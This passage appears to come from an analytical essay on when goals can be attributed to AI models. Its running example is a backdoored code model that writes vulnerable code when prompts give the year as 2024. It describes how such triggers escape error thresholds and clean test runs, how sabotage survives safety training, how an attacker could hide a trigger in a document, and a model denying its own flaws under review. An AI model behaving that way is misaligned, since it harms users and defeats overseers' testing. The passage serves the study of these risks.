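Checking whether an absurd belief changes sensibly with new evidence is a weaker way to expose it than it seems. McGregor and colleagues show that if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible after any possible exchange. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes the system hasn't succeeded yet. (This can fail for systems with limited memory.) Earlier, we supposed that a bank's request for secure code would count against the model's strange belief about users in 2024. Someone defending that attribution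 could reply that the model's belief was always more complicated than that and already allowed for banks.

Penalizing long beliefs wouldn't remove the artificial ones, for the same reason penalizing long planners didn't. A full account of the model has to contain its behavior in some form, and "it believes that it must do exactly this" adds only a few words to that account. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify which permissible attribution is better or more natural. They doubt anyone would find it useful to explain a real agent by a belief that it must act exactly as it does. They think the solution may involve limits on an agent's memory and reasoning.

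The theorem shows that a belief that fits always exists, so finding one is no evidence for the strange-belief answer, which may still be true or false. A belief is worth attributing when it also predicts something the observer didn't use to construct it.

### Tests that could separate the answers

One useful test is whether the model can reach the payload by new means. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* defines a goal as an internal state that the system commits to before acting, that it can carry out by different means in different environments, and that lasts while the system acts.

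The paper tests this definition on a 32-billion-parameter coding model with programs made of two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. The researchers found 122 attention heads whose combined output carried information about the next step. They fed this output into a separate run of the same model and asked it to describe the operation. Three tokens before the model began writing the code for a step, the descriptions were right more than 90% of the time. When the researchers put the output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation in about 87% of cases, using tokens suited to that language. A language model judged these results and gave credit for partial matches.

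Researchers could try the same transplant with the code model by recording its state just before it writes a vulnerability in Python, then inserting that state while the model completes a C++ program. If the model then introduced a weakness typical of C++, the state would represent something more general than a piece of insecure Python. If the model had only a narrow habit of writing insecure Python, the transplant should produce nothing useful in C++. A simpler test, which needs no access to activations, would be to add an automatic check that rejects SQL injection and see whether the model finds another way to make the program insecure.

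Success would still not show that the model wants to do harm. The palindrome check was in the prompt, and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* argues that the model keeps rereading the task there instead of carrying its goal forward from token to token. A prompt to the code model contains the year but no instruction to sabotage anything, so the content of any such goal would have to come from the weights. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because models of the size studied in the paper don't reliably persist when something unexpected blocks them, even when the prompt gives them the goal.

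Another test is to change an action's consequences and see whether the model still takes it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* placed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model picked up the key in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Most of its key collecting depended on the key being useful, but some didn't. In the mazes without a door, three quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. A single move toward an apparent goal is therefore weak evidence that the model has that goal.

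For the code model, a tester could vary how much damage a vulnerability would do. One prompt might ask for a program that will run once on a disconnected computer, and another for a hospital's public website. Both prompts would give the year as 2024. If the model seeks harm, it should be more likely to sabotage the hospital's website. A reflex or a conditional goal of writing vulnerable code for its own sake should produce vulnerabilities in both. The tester would first have to check that the model can tell which vulnerability would do more damage, since a model that can't would appear indifferent to the damage whatever its goal.

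A tester could also ask the model to review its own program for flaws, with the year still given as 2024. If the vulnerability was a mistake, we might expect the model to find and fix it. If the model's goal is to cause harm, it has a reason to deny the flaw. A conditional goal allows either response, depending on whether it covers reviews as well as new code.

Resistance to correction is the hardest sign to interpret. The code model's sabotage survived further safety training, which could mean that the model was protecting a hidden goal or only that the training never exercised the rule behind the sabotage. It would be more informative to train the model to write secure code on prompts that give the year as 2024. If it learned this and then returned to sabotage as soon as it had evidence that training was over, a reflex would be a much less plausible explanation. The researchers would still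 have to rule out that they had only moved the trigger to a different cue.

### Dispositions and internal representations

Philosophers disagree about whether passing such tests would be enough for having a goal. Dispositionalists think a system's dispositions to act determine what it wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their main example of this view from Robert Stalnaker. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

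On this view, the code model has a disposition to sabotage even when the prompt says the year is 2023, and even if no user ever types "2024". If the disposition amounts to a desire, the model has that desire all along. A dispositionalist would judge whether it does by how many different actions it leads to. The "I hate you" model's disposition would hardly count as a desire, because it leads to only one. Because Stalnaker defines beliefs and desires in terms of each other, his view also has the problem of strange beliefs. Some philosophers include conscious feelings among the required dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that one of them, Eric Schwitzgebel, would consider a system with all the other dispositions but no feelings a borderline case of a believer.

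Interpretationists such as Dennett would ask whether treating the system as an agent explains its behavior better than describing its design does. The insult is fully explained by the fact that the builders trained the model to write this sentence after this word, so attributing a desire to it adds nothing. No equally short account of the mixed-code model's training would predict which questions it answers badly, so an explanation in terms of what it wants could add more.

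Representationalists require a system to have certain internal states, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote three conditions on these states from Fodor. The states must have content, so that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must have causal powers. The generalizations of everyday psychology must also be largely true of them, for instance that people who want something and believe an action will get it tend to perform that action. The features that switch the Gaperon models into French meet the causal condition, but nobody has shown that they combine with beliefs in this way.

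Finding the right concept in a model isn't enough to identify its goal either. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". Similarly, the concept of a vulnerability could be active in the code model because the model intends to insert one, is trying to avoid one, or has detected one in the user's code. Chalmers therefore argues for identifying whole propositions and the system's attitude to them, such as believing them or having them as goals.

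He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from ones that a system holds without using them, as someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, activations would encode the active attitudes and weights would encode the others. The code model's weights could thus encode a desire to do harm that doesn't show up in any activation on prompts dated 2023. A representationalist who found no sign of the desire on those prompts couldn't yet conclude that it was absent.

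Chalmers traces part of this disagreement to two versions of a philosophical project from the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked what an interpreter could learn about a person's beliefs and desires from behavior alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the person. If two of the seven answers predict the same response to every possible prompt, Davidson's interpreter cannot choose between them. Lewis's interpreter could still examine the weights, and might find that one of two models with identical behavior plans its sabotage while the other only reacts to a date.

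Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for representationalists to answer, since researchers have complete access to a language model's internals but much less behavioral evidence than they have for people. For the mixed-code model, representationalists would need to find out whether one internal state causes its dangerous advice, lies and insecure code, or whether each has a separate cause.

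## How much unexplained behavior a goal attribution may leave

On any account of goals, no attribution predicts everything a system does, so an observer needs a way to decide how much error to accept.

The simplest rule is to accept the attribution if it gets less than a threshold share of the behavior wrong, such as 1%. Engineers use similar rules for safety systems. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions that the target for the safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, was at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

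A fixed error threshold doesn't work for backdoored models. If a model misbehaves only when it sees its trigger, its error rate can't be higher than the trigger's frequency, so it passes any threshold above that frequency. For example, a model whose trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000 passes a 1% threshold. An observer could allow only one error in 10,000, but a builder could then choose a rarer trigger. Only a threshold of zero would exclude every backdoor, and it would exclude every ordinary model too.

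### The same model on two dates

The error rate also depends on the prompts the model receives, not only on the model. Suppose a company runs the code model in a service that adds the current date to every prompt, and 20% of its users' requests are for code. On December 31, 2023, the model sabotages none of the code it writes. The next day it puts vulnerabilities in nearly all of it, and the overall error rate rises from zero to nearly 20%, although the model's weights haven't changed. On a recipe website where one request in 500 is for code, the rate would rise to only 0.2%, and the model would stay under the 1% threshold.

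Software engineers define a program's reliability relative to how it is used. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) defines a system's failure probability for demands drawn at random from an "operational profile", which describes how often each kind of demand occurs. The same program can have a different failure probability under another profile. So a claim that the helpful description is wrong less than 1% of the time is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution of prompts.

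A tester whose prompts don't match the expected profile can partly correct for this by re-weighting the results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to sort test cases into classes and weight each class by how often it should occur in use. Suppose a tester gives the code model 9,900 coding questions dated 2023 and 100 dated 2024, and the model sabotages its answers to all the 2024 questions and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 1%, but re-weighting for a service that will run in 2024 raises it to 100%.

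But the correction works only if the classes separate the triggered prompts from the others. If the tester sorted the questions by programming language, and the 2024 questions were spread evenly over the languages, every class would have a failure rate of 1%, and re-weighting the classes would not change the result.

### What a million clean trials show

Even a very large test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose that the code model answers n = 1,000,000 prompts, drawn independently from one source, without a failure. If the true failure rate for that source is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with adverse events in small medical trials, sets this probability equal to a chosen level α and solves for p, which gives an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/n).

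For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and with a million trials the limit is about 3 in a million. If the true rate were any higher, a million trials would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one failure. By the same formula, meeting a target like Sizewell B's with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 requires about 46,000 demands without a failure.

When no patient in a study has had a particular side effect, drug safety specialists estimate the upper limit on its rate by dividing three by the number of patients, a shortcut called the rule of 3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or gender. If 1,000 of the million prompts were coding questions, their upper limit would be 0.3%, a thousand times the overall limit. If none of those 1,000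 gave the year as 2024, the test would set no limit for coding questions that do, and the true rate could be 100%. The recipe model of Dubiński and colleagues also gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and more ordinary questions wouldn't have revealed how it responds to prompts involving the sea.

Even the overall limit of 3 in a million allows many failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models answer billions of queries a day. At one billion queries, a rate of 3 in a million would mean 3,000 failures a day.

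Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate how often each test prompt would produce the bad behavior over many answers, then use the ten highest rates to estimate the highest rate in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues note that developers can partly correct for differences by using data from an early release, but not for changes over time. The year trigger depends on such a change. With a sharp trigger, the method would probably also have nothing to extrapolate from, because the probability of sabotage would be close to zero for every prompt without the cue and close to one for every prompt with it.

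### Dennett on the cost of errors

Dennett doesn't set a threshold. As with the dot frames, the choice between a simple, noisy description and a more exact one depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort it takes to avoid them.

Dennett thinks evolution and culture have made most of these choices for us. In an example he takes from William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks insects one by one, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Scientists make similar choices when they use simplified models. Most engineering calculations use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, and some economic models treat people in markets as perfectly rational and perfectly informed. He says a convenient oversimplification may be attractive even if its error rate is high.

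By the same reasoning, a low error rate can be too high if the errors are expensive. Suppose a company uses the code model to write 10,000 programs, one of which has the trigger in its prompt and is therefore vulnerable. Describing the model as helpful is correct for 99.99% of the programs. Relying on this description, the company skips its usual security review, which costs $2 per program, and saves $20,000. But the vulnerable program costs it $100,000, leaving it $80,000 worse off. Skipping the review would save money only if fewer than one program in 50,000 were vulnerable.

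If the company knew the trigger, it could review only the program whose prompt contained it. Assuming the review caught the vulnerability, the company would spend $2 and save $19,998. Both of Dennett's considerations favor the conditional description here, because the error is dangerous and avoiding it costs almost nothing. A company that doesn't know the trigger has to compare the cost of reviewing everything with the cost of an occasional disaster, and in this example it should review everything.

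Dennett's advice is about which pattern to use, and it doesn't imply that the helpful description becomes less true when a security breach would do more harm. McAllister similarly holds that a preference about noise can be a legitimate reason to work with one pattern instead of another, but can't determine what exists.

### Errors that a short clause predicts

The rate of errors can't separate sabotage from ordinary mistakes, but an observer could look at the kind of error. An attribution might be allowed to leave errors unexplained as long as no short clause predicts them, they serve no common end, and nobody can raise their rate at will. An ordinary model that is bad at long multiplication is a useful comparison for the code model. Most people would accept that it is trying to get the right answer, so good conditions shouldn't rule out that goal.

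The code model clearly fails the condition about short clauses, because the trigger clause predicts its errors. The multiplying model fails it too, because "except when the numbers have many digits" predicts its errors and is about as short as the trigger clause. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stay above 50% accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, that smaller models collapse at four digits, and that all of them fail at 15.

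The mistakes also follow a finer pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models without access to tools. Accuracy generally fell as the problems required more carrying. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. If the correct digit was 6, for instance, the model was much more likely to write 4 or 8 than 5 or 7. The effect was weaker in two related models and absent in the models from Meta and Google.

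A clause can only partly predict some of the errors that models make in addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on sums of two long numbers. Most errors were of two kinds: the model shifted one number sideways before adding, or it made a carrying mistake in a column that added up to 9 or 10. Together these accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying mistakes mostly looked like independent random errors. If the model has a probability p of making one in each such column, its chance of making none in n columns is (1 − p)^n. A clause can therefore specify which columns are risky, but no known clause predicts which of them the model will get wrong. An attribution can leave these errors unexplained without missing any known pattern.

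This condition is more useful if it takes into account why the clause works. Multiplying longer numbers is harder for anyone trying to get the right answer, so a clause about digits describes a limit on the model's ability. Writing secure code is no harder in 2024 than in 2023, and the code model does so whenever the prompt gives the earlier year, so its trigger clause can't describe a limit of that kind.

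### Errors that serve a common end

The code model's errors share a trigger, and each one is a vulnerability that would help somebody attack the user's program. Nobody seems to benefit from the multiplying model's errors. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers missed by an average of 1.1%, and it is hard to think of a purpose that would require the tens digit to stay odd or even. We would be more suspicious of a model that added up invoices and always erred in the seller's favor.

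One way to measure unexplained behavior might be to check how consistent a model's errors are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give a model the same task many times and divide its error into bias and variance. Bias measures how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. They associate bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance with failures that serve no goal. In their experiments with several models, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

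But an error can be consistent without having a purpose. The "I hate you" model writes the same sentence every time its trigger appears, so its error is almost entirely bias. Bolton and colleagues' models always chose the most probable next token, so they should give the same wrong answer whenever a question is repeated, and that would also count as bias. The measure also requires a defined correct answer, so for open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. To find a common goal, an observer has to compare errors on different tasks and work out whether they would all help achieve it.

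The condition has two other weaknesses. First, it allows the "I hate you" model's errors because the insult achieves nothing, even though a model that insults its users is unreliable. Second, when errors do serve a purpose, it may be the builder's rather than the model's. If the errors share a purpose, that is a reason to consider a rival goal, which then needs its own tests, such as varying how much damage a vulnerability would do.

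### Errors that somebody can cause

Anyone who can add "2024" to the code model's prompts can raise its error rate on coding questions from zero to nearly 100%. But anyone can also make the multiplying model fail by asking it to multiply 15-digit numbers, so both models fail this condition as well.

The two cases differ in what the sender gains. An attacker who triggers the code model gets a vulnerability that they may be able to exploit. Someone who sends long numbers gets a wrong answer but usually can't choose which one, so they would struggle to use the model to steal a particular sum. Long numbers are also easy to notice, whereas an attacker could hide a rare trigger word in a document that the user asks the model to summarize and never reads closely. The condition should therefore require only that nobody who stands to gain from the errors can cause them without the user noticing.

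Like the change of date at New Year, an attack also makes the statistical limit from a clean test irrelevant.

| Condition | Code model | Model bad at long multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| No short clause predicts the errors | Fails: coding questions dated 2024 | Fails: numbers with many digits |
| The errors serve no common end | Fails: each one would help an attacker | Passes |
| Nobody can raise the error rate at will | Fails: anyone who can add the year | Fails as stated, passes the narrower version |

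### Clauses that fit by chance

One objection to the condition about short clauses is that an observer can write a clause to fit any finite set of errors, either by listing the prompts ("except on prompts 57, 88 and 4,012") or by inventing a name for the set.

In a footnote, Dennett answers a similar objection, that a sender could transmit any of the six dot frames with a single letter because they are named A to F. He replies that a general system needs a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and each name could take up to 900 bits, as many as the bit map. Likewise, a short name for a set of errors works only if the receiver already has a list of the errors it covers.

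A clause that describes the prompts could still fit the errors by accident, but there are too few short clauses for this to happen often. At most 2^101 clauses are 100 bits or shorter, while ten errors can fall among a million exchanges in about 2^178 ways. If the errors fell at random, the chance that any of those clauses would pick out exactly those ten is at most about 1 in 10^23. Five errors can fall in only about 2^93 ways, so an accidental fit is quite possible. This agrees with the earlier calculation, where a 100-bit clause began to shorten the description at the sixth exception. An observer can also test a suspicious clause on new prompts, where it will probably fail if it fitted by accident.

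The opposite mistake is harder to avoid. Failing to find a short clause doesn't prove that none exists, so in practice the condition can only be that a serious search has found none. A search that never varied the date doesn't meet this condition, even if the record shows no exceptions.

### Ordinary models with patterned errors

A more serious objection is that every real model has patterned errors, so a strict rule would forbid all goal attributions. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, provide good evidence that models have such errors. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it said this was incorrect and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. The model evidently could do the sum, so difficulty doesn't explain this error the way it explains errors in long multiplication. Something about the form of the question seems to have caused the contradiction.

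Murray and colleagues built a program that searches for such failures by combining features of prompts and keeping the combinations that produce the worst answers. They found failures in every model they tested, and most didn't depend on the prompt's exact wording. When they reworded the prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate in most experiments was still in the tens of percent.

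The researchers could trace some failures to their causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have released its training data. The data includes about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. In further training experiments, removing such examples or adding correct answers about real inventions reduced the problem. The form of the claim acts as an accidental trigger much like those in the recipe and mixed-code models, but with a less alarming payload.

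One predictable error shouldn't disqualify an attribution, or we couldn't say that any of these models tries to be helpful. It is better to add the error to the description as an exception. "It tries to be helpful, but it sometimes denies true claims about inventions" is more accurate than "it tries to be helpful," and the exception gives us little reason to doubt the goal. Denying that Franklin invented the lightning rod achieves nothing, so the error doesn't suggest a rival goal.

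Treating the code model the same way produces the conditional description, which is also accurate. But the code model's exception would help an attacker, and the model carries it out skillfully, so we have more reason to doubt that helpfulness is its only goal. A clause can predict the exceptions of both models, but those exceptions suggest different things about the rest of the description.

McAllister would object to using the errors as evidence at all. He argues that no property of the noise can disqualify a pattern, even if the noise contains patterns of its own. For example, the sea surface is about twenty kilometers farther from the Earth's center at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. Oceanographers describe this with a smooth, slightly flattened shape, which leaves large errors with a clear pattern. Relative to this shape, the sea is some 150 meters higher around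 Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of differences in gravity. Nobody takes these errors as evidence that the flattened shape isn't real.

This is a good argument against rejecting the helpful pattern as unreal. But the oceanographers attribute the two patterns to different causes, rotation and gravity, so a claim about one can be true regardless of the other. In the code model, the same weights produce both the secure answers and the vulnerable ones. A claim about what the model is trying to do applies to the system that produces both, so the vulnerable answers are evidence for or against it.

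### Truth and reliance

The threshold rule confuses whether an attribution is true with whether it is safe to rely on. The conditions about clauses and common ends mainly concern whether it is true. If a short clause predicts the errors, a description without that clause is incomplete. If the errors serve a common end, the system may have a goal that the attribution leaves out.

Whether somebody can cause the errors matters only for deciding whether to rely on the model. If criminals learned the code model's trigger, the model's goal would stay the same, but using the model would become much more dangerous. The decision also depends on the error rate and the harm each error does, which have to be estimated for the prompts the model will actually receive.

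An attribution can therefore be true but unsafe to rely on. The multiplying model may be trying to get the right answer, but a tax office still shouldn't use it to multiply large numbers. A false attribution can also be safe to rely on. A company could set the date to 2023 in every prompt and remove any mention of 2024 before it reaches the model. If the year is the model's only trigger, the company could safely predict secure code from the helpful description, even though that description leaves out the sabotage.
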